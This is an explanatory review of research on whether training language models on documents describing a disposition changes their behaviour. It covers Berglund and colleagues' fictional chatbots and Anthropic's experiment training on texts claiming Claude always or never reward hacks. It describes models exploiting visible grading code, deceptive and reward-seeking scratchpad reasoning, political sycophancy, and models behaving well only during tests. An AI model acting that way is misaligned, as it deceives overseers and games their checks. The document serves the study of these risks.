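# When training documents describing a disposition fail to change model behaviour

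## What it means for a description to fail

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of writing. Some of that writing is about AI systems, including news reports, research papers, science fiction, and sometimes documents that a developer has produced to describe the model's character. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether training on such descriptions changes how a model behaves. Often the model can repeat what the documents said but still acts much as it did before.

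*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that nobody can demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet. Developers would like descriptions to work because a text that conveyed the underlying character might cover the situations that the examples miss. But if models take on the character they read about, years of stories about AIs turning on people could also produce AIs that do so. OpenAI's research post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

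### How a chatbot comes about

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer runs the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjusts it at each step to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions in the style of an exam paper.

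Post-training turns the base model into one that replies to users. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training makes the Assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users, the default, but the same network can still write dialogue for other characters, such as a pirate.

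Midtraining comes between these two stages. The relevant kind here is alignment midtraining, which Baines and colleagues define as training a base model on documents that look like pretraining text and contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour. The documents are prose rather than conversations between a user and an assistant. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses the same kind of text, written by another language model so that every article, post and paper treats a chosen claim as true. The two terms overlap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses "SDF" for training a base model before it has seen any chat, which others would call midtraining. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) applies SDF to a finished reasoning model.

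Making the documents mainly requires variety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a method in which a language model lists 75 types of document for each key fact, such as a blog post or an academic paper, then 40 ideas for each type, then writes between one and ten documents for each idea. This produces between 3,000 and 30,000 documents per fact. The model under study then trains on them by predicting the next token, exactly as in pretraining. Baines and colleagues also mix in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, a common way to keep the model from forgetting everything else.

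### Describing a trait and demonstrating it

In an invented example, a developer wants its model, Tessel, to ask the user before deleting any file. The developer could train Tessel on descriptions, meaning text that states how an agent behaves, such as a trade magazine article reporting that Tessel, a file-management AI, always asks before deleting files. Or it could train Tessel on demonstrations, such as a conversation in which a user asks to delete an old project folder and the assistant lists the 212 files in it and asks whether to go ahead.

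Both kinds of text can go through the same training procedure, but they make different outputs more likely. The demonstration makes the model more likely to answer a deletion request with a question, which is the behaviour itself. The magazine article raises the probability of the words "always asks" in an article about Tessel. Nothing in the training objective requires the model to connect those words with what it does when a user gives it a full disk. If the model makes the connection anyway, without a single example of the behaviour, it has gone from what *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) calls declarative information to procedural knowledge.

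Kutasov and colleagues argue that documents are better than chat data for teaching a model new knowledge, because a model picks up most of its facts from documents in pretraining and mostly learns from chat data how to use them. But they also warn that a model may memorise a document without internalising it, so knowledge may not be enough.

The two kinds of text are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A short story in which Tessel finds a full disk and stops to ask is a document, but its content is close to a demonstration. About half the documents in the usual corpus of Baines and colleagues contain worked examples of the rules they set out, so training "on documents" does not always mean training on descriptions alone.

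Recall is whether the model can state the trait when asked, and enactment is whether it behaves that way when nobody has mentioned the trait. A developer who tests Tessel by asking "What do you do before deleting a file?" has measured recall, not enactment, even if the answer sounds like a promise.

### What has to go right

A series of steps must all succeed for the magazine article to change what happens to a user's files, and a failure at each step leaves different traces.

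The model must first learn the claim. If it has not, it will answer a direct question about Tessel with a guess or something any AI might say. A model that can complete the magazine's sentence but cannot answer the same question when it is reworded has only memorised the text, and this should have little effect on its behaviour.

The model must then recall the claim in the right situation. A user might write "the disk is full, sort it out" without mentioning Tessel or any rule about asking. Using information from training that the prompt does not contain is called out-of-context reasoning, and it is harder than answering a question that contains the relevant keywords. When recall fails, the model can state the rule perfectly in one conversation and delete files without asking in the next. If it writes out its reasoning before acting, that reasoning doesn't mention the rule. Adding a hint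 to the prompt restores the behaviour.

The model also has to apply the claim to the character it is playing. Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from analytic philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He does not take it because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A model can likewise learn facts about Tessel without applying them to itself. The sign of this is that it asks before deleting when a prompt opens with "You are Tessel" or when it writes a story about Tessel, but deletes without asking when it answers as itself. A name can also have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues saw markedly more misconduct in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, and they take this as a sign that the model had partly stepped out of its trained character.

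A model that has recalled a rule and taken it as its own may still not follow it, because of competing habits. Pretraining text contains many scripts that delete files without warning, and post-training may have rewarded finishing the job without bothering the user. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training has thin coverage. Such failures tend to be partial. Tessel asks before deleting holiday photographs but not log files, or stops asking once the user mentions a deadline. The model's written reasoning helps with the diagnosis but does not always settle it. Baines and colleagues found models that quoted the documents in their reasoning and then chose against them, but the researchers could not tell whether those models were ignoring some of the rules or had failed to remember them.

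Finally, the trait has to survive later training. Researchers can detect a failure here only by measuring the trait twice, once soon after training on the documents and once at the end. If they test only the finished Assistant, they cannot distinguish a trait that later training removed from one that never formed. The early measurement is awkward, though, because a base model does not reliably act as an assistant.

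A model can recall a description perfectly and still often fail to act on it, because acting on it takes several steps whose probabilities of success multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tessel can always state the rule but has an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each of three further steps: recalling the rule in the situation, applying it to itself, and following it against habit. Tessel would then ask before deleting in about 34% of cases.

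### Measuring uptake

Uptake is the change in enactment that the documents caused, as a share of the change that was possible:

uptake = (treated rate − control rate) / (ceiling − control rate)

The treated rate is how often the model trained on the documents shows the behaviour. The control rate is how often a comparison model that wasn't trained on the documents shows it. The ceiling is the highest rate the test could realistically record, for instance the rate in a model whose prompt states the rule.

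In another example with invented numbers, each model gets 100 requests to clear disk space. The control model asks before deleting 20 times, the treated model 35 times, and a model with the rule in its prompt 95 times. Uptake is (35 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 0.20, so the documents produced a fifth of the change that the prompt did. If the treated model had asked only 10 times, uptake would be −0.13, meaning the documents had made the model ask less often.

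Unlike raw percentages, the formula corrects for different starting points, but it cannot make two tests equivalent. Suppose a second researcher sets the ceiling by training a model on demonstrations, and that model asks in 60 cases. The same two models now give 15 / 40, or 0.38, although neither has changed. Tests also differ in their graders and in the difficulty of their requests, and a model that scores well on tidy one-line commands may do badly on a three-hour task. The value can distinguish no effect from some effect, and some from most, but a difference between 0.25 and 0.20 across two studies is meaningless.

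### How a null result can mislead

A finding of no uptake applies only to the dose, test and pair of models used. The dose, meaning the number of tokens of description in the training data, may have been too small. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own experiment, which used about 340 million tokens. The dose needed also depends on the model. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues trained showed no effect at any dose they gave it, although larger models responded to the same documents.

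Noise can hide a small effect or make one appear where there is none. In the invented case above, with 100 requests per model, the sampling error on the 15-point difference is about 12 points either way, so the true uptake could lie anywhere from roughly 0.04 to 0.36. Sending more requests is an inexpensive way to narrow that range, but it doesn't address the variation between training runs. That variation is expensive to measure, and Baines and colleagues, like many others, trained most of their models only once.

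A control that already behaves well leaves little room for improvement. If the control asks before deleting in 80 cases, the treated model in 85, and the ceiling is 95, uptake is 0.33, but the same sampling error now gives a range from about −0.4 to about 1. Khursheed and colleagues had a similar problem when training a model on a constitution, a document of rules for the model's character. Their model already partly followed the rules on honesty and avoiding harm before any training, so they added preferences it did not have, for certain cheeses and for American companies, to test whether the training had worked. Baines and colleagues designed their test to leave room for change. They used a choice between options at different prices, and adjusted the prices to try to make the control pick each about equally often.

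A null result can be correct and still be misread if the test is far from the situations in the documents. If every document shows Tessel tidying office folders and the test has it migrating a database, a failure to ask is little evidence about how it handles office folders. It is some evidence that the documents did not produce general caution, which matters if the developer was hoping for that. Several tests at increasing distance from the documents are more useful than one, since they show where the behaviour stops.

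Training on thousands of documents can also make a model a worse assistant, and a model that follows instructions poorly may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the trait. In Khursheed and colleagues' work, scores on science questions and instruction-following fell after SDF and recovered almost fully in later training, so a test at the low point would have measured this damage along with any change in the trait. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, examined public models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have some flaw. Among 18,584 outputs from a group of models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI or the fictional laboratory in those documents, and graders judged 41% of a sample of these leaks to be completely unrelated to the prompt. Commenters called much of the note's other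 evidence weak, and one who had helped build the models attributed their broken reasoning to an unusual chat format, but the leaks are harder to dismiss.

Damage to a model's abilities can also look like success. A Tessel that can no longer delete anything will score very well on a count of files deleted without permission. Baines and colleagues found a milder form of this in a programming test, where models solved more of the problems designed to call for certain rules, but did so by working around the rules. They advise against concluding from a model's success at the task that it has adopted a rule.

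Whether a description appears to fail can depend on the control. The model as it was before training on the documents has seen neither the descriptions nor the extra training, so comparing it with the treated model mixes the effects of both. Suppose that extra training of any kind makes Tessel hastier and cuts its rate of asking from 20% to 10%, while the descriptions add 10 points. The treated model then asks 20% of the time, which is the same as the original model but 10 points more than a control trained on the same quantity of unrelated text and then put through the same later stages. Baines and colleagues use a control of this kind. Berglund and colleagues, in one of their experiments, use a stricter one, which keeps the rest of the training set and removes only the descriptions of the trait in question.

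Comparing against a model trained on unrelated text cannot fully isolate the effect of what documents say about a trait, because the documents also make the subject more prominent, however they portray it. OpenAI trained one model on stories of well-behaved AIs and another on stories of badly behaved ones. On OpenAI's chat tests, both scored at least as well as a model trained on neither.

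## Fictional chatbots: models that could recite a description but not follow it

Research on whether models act on descriptions in their training data grew out of a worry about safety tests. Researchers publish papers on how they test models, and those papers end up in the training data of later models. A model that connected such a paper with its own situation might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, even if it had never been trained on examples of either behaviour. In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with invented chatbots. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family, which are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. However, researchers were still using the invented chatbots in 2025.

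### Seven chatbots

The training text described seven fictitious chatbots but contained no examples of them responding to prompts. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective. Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a tweet, and Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative. Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

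In the standard test prompt, Pangolin was given the input "What's the weather like?", and the model continued the text after Pangolin's name and a colon. Any reply in German counted as correct. The researchers asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged accuracy over all seven.

This is a fairly lenient test. The prompt names the chatbot, so the model doesn't have to infer that the description applies to itself, and GPT-3 had already seen the tasks in pretraining. The model only has to go from the chatbot's name to the described behaviour without writing out intermediate reasoning.

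In the first version (Experiment 1a), the training set described each chatbot in a single sentence, repeated 300 times. GPT-3-175B, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%. It had scored 2% before this training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training on the copies five times produced a lower score than training on them once.

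For Experiment 1b, ChatGPT reworded each description 300 times, for example as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and a check by hand confirmed that no rewording contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%. Another version of the experiment added three chatbots with both descriptions and 50 demonstrations each, intended to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour. Without rewording, the demonstrations did not raise accuracy above the 2% baseline. With them, rewording a tenth of the descriptions was enough to beat the baseline, and rewording all of them raised GPT-3-175B's accuracy to 37%.

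An average over seven tasks can conceal large differences between them, because a perfect score on one chatbot adds about 14 points. The individual scores that average to 37% are very uneven, as are those of the smallest GPT-3 model under the same training.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | GPT-3-175B | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Repeats one fixed sentence | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym | 70% | 0% |
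| Aardvark | Gives the calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Extracts the name | 10% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Labels the sentiment | 10% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's description contains the sentence Quokka is supposed to say, so following the description hardly differs from reciting it. On the other six chatbots, GPT-3-175B averaged about 25% and the smallest model about 2%. Every GPT-3 model scored zero on Pangolin, the paper's main example.

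Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3-175B averaged between 19% and 42% across five formats, and did best with the one used in the training demonstrations, in which the chatbot thinks aloud before it replies. Berglund and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with an example of another chatbot following its description, as a hint. In one format this cut accuracy from 34% to 8%.

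### Why rewording may help

If one sentence appears 300 times, the model can predict every word by memorizing it, so it doesn't need to learn the fact in a form it could use with other prompts. Three hundred different sentences are harder to memorize, and they all share the link between Pangolin and German.

That account is plausible, but Berglund and colleagues leave the reason open. They suggest that word order may play a part. Training a model on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not make it more likely to produce Smith's name when a prompt began with the mayor of Icardsville. Rewording the descriptions to vary the order would avoid this problem. But word order can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's sample descriptions and the test prompt both put the chatbot's name first.

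A result from a different kind of training fits the idea that models learn shortcuts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a mathematical function known only by a codename, then asked the model to describe the function. It almost never could when training was able to adjust every layer of the network, but its accuracy was high when they trained only one early or middle layer. They suspect that the smaller change left less room for overfitting, or fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to anything else. Rewording the training data may also reduce overfitting.

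### Combining two documents

Experiment 1c replaced the chatbot's name in the prompt with an alias. For Pangolin, one alias was the AI assistant made by a company called Latent. Some documents linked Pangolin to the alias and others linked Pangolin to German, but none contained both the alias and the task, so the model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9% on average, less than it would have scored by playing one chatbot perfectly and failing at all the others.

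Berglund and colleagues still count this as evidence that models can combine information from two documents. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions, which is hard to explain any other way. But the models scored close to zero on the other tasks, and the German replies largely disappeared under other prompt formats.

Stronger models had the same trouble. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts separately to four newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models could recall each fact perfectly and combined the facts well when they wrote out their reasoning, but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly. Although the questions tested facts rather than behaviour, they isolate the step that Experiment 1c added. A model that reasons in writing before it acts may overcome this problem, provided something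 in the situation prompts it to recall the first fact.

### What larger models did better

Berglund and colleagues measured recall separately, by asking the models what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts not seen in training, and checking the answers for keywords. With enough reworded descriptions, even the smallest models reached the best possible score. The extra data improved their ability to act on what they recalled much less. Larger models acted on the descriptions more often, and needed less data both to recall them and to act on them.

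It would be easy to conclude that bigger models are better at turning knowledge into behaviour. Part of the gain has a duller cause, which is that small models are bad at the tasks themselves. A small model may connect Aardvark with calling codes and still not know the code for Zimbabwe. The score in the test is roughly a product:

accuracy from training alone = accuracy when the prompt states the task × share of that accuracy that remains when it doesn't

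Only the second factor is about descriptions. To measure the first, Berglund and colleagues put the task instruction in the prompt, after some unrelated examples of following instructions, and found that accuracy rose with model size there too. It was higher than accuracy from training alone at every size. The gap widened from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to the largest, but the ratio of the two accuracies showed no consistent trend. Quokka's fixed sentence takes little skill to produce, yet accuracy on it rose from 60% to 100% across the four GPT-3 models. This gives some reason to think that the second factor improves too, although Quokka's task is the closest to plain recall.

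Later evidence for a size trend is thin. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refuses medical questions. They also trained it on statements, phrased in 200 ways, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts missing from those conversations. Over 20 training runs, the statements raised the log-odds of answering by 0.58 on average. Meinke and Evans compare this to raising the chance of answering from 1% to 3%, which would be too small a change for users to notice, although a shift of 0.58 actually raises 1% to just under 2%.

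In their second task, models wrote profiles of teachers from different countries after reading statements about whether most teachers there are men or women. The statements measurably affected even a model with 330 million parameters, and the effect grew far less between that size and 175 billion parameters than scores on most benchmarks do. Unlike Pangolin's description, these statements were contradicted by other training examples, so both results can be right. Greater size may help a model follow a description that nothing else in its training contradicts, but help little when other training does contradict it.

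### A description that waits for a reward

The third experiment in the 2023 paper is the one that should most trouble anybody relying on a null result. Berglund and colleagues took LLaMA-7B models trained on the chatbot descriptions and put them through reinforcement learning, with prompts that asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply y was

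R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how positive the review is, and is_german(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts were in English and never hinted at the bonus. The control models had missed only the Pangolin descriptions, less than a tenth of the data.

The control models learned to write glowing reviews in English but never found the bonus, and their reward levelled off at about 0.94. After 500 training steps, the models trained on documents about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

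Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model actually produces. Suppose, to use an invented number, that reading about Pangolin makes one reply in 500 come out in German. A test with 100 questions would probably contain no German replies. A training run samples thousands of replies, so it will include some, and each one receives about ten times the usual reward, which makes further German replies more likely. The description therefore only had to make the behaviour happen occasionally. In the standard chatbot test, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German just 9% of the time.

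The reward did not teach the models to follow descriptions in general. Narwhal was described as speaking Spanish in this version of the experiment, but its share of Spanish replies rose only from 0.01% to 0.15%. Some German also appeared in other chatbots' replies, at most a tenth as often as in Pangolin's.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar head start in a newer model. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Then they fine-tuned each model on ordinary answers in seven rounds, raising the share of such words each round. The GPT-4o trained on the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a GPT-4o without that training took all seven. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant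 difference.

The control here is weaker than the one in the film-review experiment, because it had no equivalent training on other text and the descriptions also taught the treated model to write shorter answers. The explanation is also uncertain. If the model had picked up the habit faster because it recognised itself as Axolotl, it should have kept giving that name as the habit grew. Instead, it gave the name most often after the second round and less often after that, apart from a spike in the fifth, while the vowel habit grew rapidly from the fourth. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have overwritten the name.

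They also tested recognition directly, by showing the models example replies and then asking for their own name and behaviour. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in at least 84% of cases after seeing one or more replies in German, up from 49% with no examples. It failed to recognise the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini recognised none. Imran and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to size, but they compared only two models on a handful of behaviours. They also did not separate skill at the task from use of the description, which the 2023 study tried to do. Baines and colleagues' smallest model, with four billion parameters, also failed to respond to its documents. None of these results replicates the original size curve on a modern family of models.

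### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues' study of Gemma offers a partial explanation of why the effects of some training spread so widely. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the safer of two options, or always the riskier, and it then described itself accordingly. They found that the training had in effect added a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction. The push was nearly the same on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar as on the training questions, and training such a vector directly worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning. For the safe version, the words closest to the vector's direction included "cautious" and "lowering". They hypothesise that the model already has a general concept of caution, connected to many kinds of output, and that training only amplifies it.

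All of that training used examples. A description of Pangolin can't work just by pushing the model towards German all the time, since that would be wrong for the other six chatbots. The closest case in the study is a model trained to take risks only when a trigger phrase appears. It did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the untrained model when asked whether it had such a trigger. It could follow the rule but not report it, the opposite of the small GPT-3 models.

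*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) tested descriptions again, using Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents about each invented character, who had two unrelated traits. Ducky, for instance, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the documents alone, the models showed each trait at or near 0% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that demonstrated only the first trait, and the second appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the character and the model. The second trait never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents.

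The effect was fairly specific. One character loves owls and acacia trees, and fine-tuning Qwen to prefer cats instead of owls produced no acacias. The second trait stayed at 10% or below across all the substitutes tested. Even without fine-tuning, a system prompt that asked for the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

The model also connected information across documents, unlike in Experiment 1c. When a second set of documents described another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. The difference may arise because fine-tuning gives the model many small updates in which to make the connection, whereas the 2023 models had to make it while answering. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism for future work. Their error bars reflect repeated sampling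 from the trained models, not repeated training, so another training run could give quite different percentages.

A model that had fully learned the owl-and-acacia documents would still have scored 0% before fine-tuning if it answered as an ordinary assistant. The test questions asked for, say, its favourite tree without naming the chatbot, whereas every prompt in the 2023 test had named it. The instructions for generating the documents also included the statement that general AI assistants have no particular preference for animals or trees.

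## Documents saying Claude does or does not cheat for reward

The 2023 experiments used fictional chatbots with harmless habits. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, for which they trained base models on documents about whether Claude, the company's own assistant, engages in reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request, and developers do worry about it. The team published the work as a blog post and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

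### Two sets of documents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets of documents. The "Anti-Reward Hacking" set (92.3 million tokens) describes a Claude that puts the user's intent above everything else and never reward hacks. The "Pro-Reward Hacking" set (149.9 million tokens) describes a Claude that cares most about maximising its reward and "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". The sets also differ on whether Anthropic's training environments are secure or vulnerable, and on whether following the user's intent or hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. The Pro set is larger because the researchers added three more facts to it, all linking the pursuit of reward to hacking.

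Neither set of documents contains an example of reward hacking. Both use words related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, so comparing them controls for the extra training and for how often the subject comes up.

The models trained on their set of documents three times. Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens, and some was visible after 16 steps. The difference in size between the sets therefore probably matters little, and a shortage of text is a poor explanation for the weak effects described below. In the Pro models, cheating peaked at step 64 and then declined. Hu and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect the schedule that sets the size of each training update.

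The base models came from an internal series in several sizes, labelled S to XL. The researchers also used a base model of Haiku, the smallest kind of Claude, from outside that series.

### Three tests of cheating

All three tests instructed the model to think in a scratchpad and told it that nobody overseeing it could read what it wrote there.

The first test used everyday requests, written by a language model, that each encouraged cutting corners. One request was for a persuasive technical review of a phone, and a reply counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down reported faults. Another model judged each reply against a criterion written for that request. Some criteria were loose. For example, a description of a painting was judged on whether it used pretentious language, which a model with no tendency to seek reward could easily do.

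The second test was for political sycophancy. A user gives personal background, including political views, and asks the model to choose between two political statements. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the answer the user would like.

The third test was the most blatant. The model had to solve simple Python problems, and the prompt showed the code that would grade its answer. Comments in that code described a weakness that let a model pass without solving the problem.

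### Up to twice the cheating, but nowhere near "always"

The first round of tests used base models, so the prompt included several example conversations, all showing honest behaviour. The results below are for the everyday requests in the two most capable models.

| Model | Measure | Before the documents | After Pro documents | After Anti documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
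| XL | Reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Cheating nearly doubled in the XL model, from 4.7% to 9.1%, but the change is tiny compared with what the documents claimed. A Claude that always cheats when given the chance would score 100%, so uptake was (9.1 − 4.7) / (100 − 4.7), or 0.046, in the XL model. It was 0.032 in Haiku. With the Anti model as the control, the values are 0.058 and 0.044, respectively.

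A ceiling of 100% is a strict standard. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often a model would cheat if its prompt told it to, and the honest examples in the prompt may have lowered the rate. But even with a ceiling of 50%, uptake in the XL model would be just under 0.10.

The Anti documents look more successful by the same formula. They describe a Claude that never cheats, so the target is zero. They removed 1.2 of the 4.7 points in the XL model (an uptake of 0.26) and 1.2 of the 4.1 points in Haiku (0.29). These values are less certain because 1.2 points is a small change and the study's error bars are 68% confidence intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. If two such intervals of equal width just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Hu and colleagues also describe no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

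Two models did not fit the pattern. The Pro documents did not increase cheating in model L, and Hu and colleagues have no explanation. The Anti documents did not reduce cheating in model S, and they attribute this to the model's general lack of ability, since 10–15% of its replies were off topic or drifted from the task both before and after training on the documents. That may be right, but model S did cheat more after the Pro documents, so its incoherence did not block every effect. Each condition had only one training run, so either exception could be due to chance.

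Reward-seeking reasoning, where the model works out in its scratchpad how to get a high score, was below 1% in every model at the start. It rose in all of them after the Pro documents, by more in the larger models. Cheating itself showed no clear trend with model size. The difference resembles the gap between recall and enactment in the chatbot experiments, since a model that writes about maximising its reward is still fairly close to repeating the documents, whereas one that hides a phone's faults has acted on them. After the Anti documents, the grader flagged many of model S's replies as reward-seeking when they only recalled facts from the training text without applying them to the request.

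The Anti documents also increased genuine reward-seeking reasoning in the XL model, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the Anti set never denying that Claude wants reward. That is a simpler explanation than a failure to learn the "not" in a denied claim, which sometimes happens in models. Some of the documents discuss maximising reward at length, to support the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. A model could learn from them both to think about its score and to earn it honestly, and the XL model did cheat less while thinking about reward more.

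### What later training removed

The next experiments used only Haiku. Hu and colleagues first trained it with what they call formatting RL, reinforcement learning that rewards only the layout of an answer. The resulting model could take all three tests without examples in the prompt, and its behaviour had otherwise changed little.

The effects of the documents carried over. Compared with the baseline, the Pro model deceived more, cheated more on the everyday requests and flattered the user's politics more. The Anti model cheated and flattered less than the baseline, and deceived about as often. On the Python problems, the prompt practically pointed out the opportunity to exploit the grading code. The Pro model tried to do so in only 0.09% of cases, despite training on millions of words about a Claude that always takes such opportunities. The baseline tried in 0.02% of cases and the Anti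 model in 0.01%, and only the Pro model ever succeeded (0.03%).

They then replaced formatting RL with two more realistic kinds of post-training. One was supervised training on conversations between a human and an assistant. The other was reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH RL), in which the reward comes from a preference model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

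| Later training | Deception and exploiting the grader | Cheating on everyday requests | Political sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting RL | Both higher after Pro | Higher after Pro, lower after Anti | Higher after Pro, lower after Anti |
| Supervised, production data | No increase left | Slightly higher after Pro, no effect of Anti | No significant effect |
| Supervised, other variants | No increase left | Slightly higher after Pro, no effect of Anti | Some effect of Pro or Anti |
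| HHH RL, standard or with a hidden scratchpad | No increase left | Slightly higher after Pro, lower after Anti | Some effect of Pro or Anti |
| HHH RL, open scratchpad | Deceptive reasoning up from 0.1% to 1.5%, no exploiting left | Slightly higher after Pro, lower after Anti | Some effect of Pro or Anti |

The worst behaviour disappeared almost everywhere. The Python result is less impressive because the rate was only 0.09% before it fell to about zero.

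The remaining effects were much weaker than those after formatting RL. Hu and colleagues warn that some of the slight increases in cheating may not be statistically significant. Reward-seeking reasoning stayed above its near-zero baseline for both sets of documents, but by less than one percentage point after supervised training and after HHH RL with a hidden scratchpad. Sycophancy differed so much between training methods that the researchers could find no pattern in whether the documents' effects on it survived. When the models had to answer the political questions immediately, without a scratchpad, the documents still affected their answers after HHH RL but not after supervised training.

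Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised training erased more than reinforcement learning did because its examples come from outside the model. It raises the probability of those examples regardless of what the model would have written, so honest replies displace dishonest ones even if the model rarely produced honest ones before. Reinforcement learning can only make replies that the model already produces more or less likely.

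Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into mathematics. They describe how a trait changes during reinforcement learning and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation reads

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / mean of w

where z is 1 for a reply that has the trait and 0 for one that does not, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability. Suppose one reply in ten flatters the user. If the reward is indifferent to flattery, flattering replies get the same average w as the others, the covariance is zero, and the share stays at 10%. If training halves the weight of flattering replies and leaves the rest alone, the share drops to about 5%. In models trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits that Soubki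 and colleagues measured.

The equation would explain why Claude's open deception disappeared under HHH RL while milder habits persisted. A preference model probably gives a low score to a lie it can recognise, but is less likely to penalise a slightly too flattering phone review and may even score it above an accurate one. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on the documents also damaged the models, which complicates the comparison with the baseline. Models trained on either set finished HHH RL with lower preference model scores, and they wrote correct Python functions less often than models that had skipped the documents. A trait may therefore seem to survive reinforcement learning partly because that training worked less well on a weakened model. Differences between the Pro and Anti models are safer evidence, since both were trained on documents.

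The RL runs in this comparison started directly from the pretrained models, so no model went through supervised training and then HHH RL, as a commercial assistant would. Hu and colleagues expect the full sequence to remove more of the documents' effect, which fits OpenAI's later finding that reasoning training removed most of the effect of its own documents.

### When a suppressed trait comes back

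In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models already trained on the documents supervised training in helpfulness but not harmlessness. At this point all the models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning, and a researcher who stopped there could have reported that the documents no longer had an effect.

The researchers then turned the everyday requests into a small reinforcement learning environment with a lenient grader, which rewarded both honest solutions and those that satisfied the literal request by cheating. Cheating increased in every model, but reward-seeking reasoning increased substantially more in the models trained on the Pro documents.

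The documents had an effect that the earlier test could not detect, much as the Pangolin documents did in the film-review experiment. The Price equation may explain how. The lenient grader rewarded cheating regardless of the reasoning that preceded it. In a Pro model, some cheating replies would also have contained reasoning about reward, so training would have strengthened both together.

A low rate of a behaviour after post-training is weak evidence that the underlying trait was erased. A better test would train the model further under conditions that favour the trait, give a control model the same training, and check whether the trait returns faster or further in the original model than in the control. Even then, the result depends on what the researcher measures. Hu and colleagues would have found no lasting effect of the documents in this experiment if they had counted only cheating.

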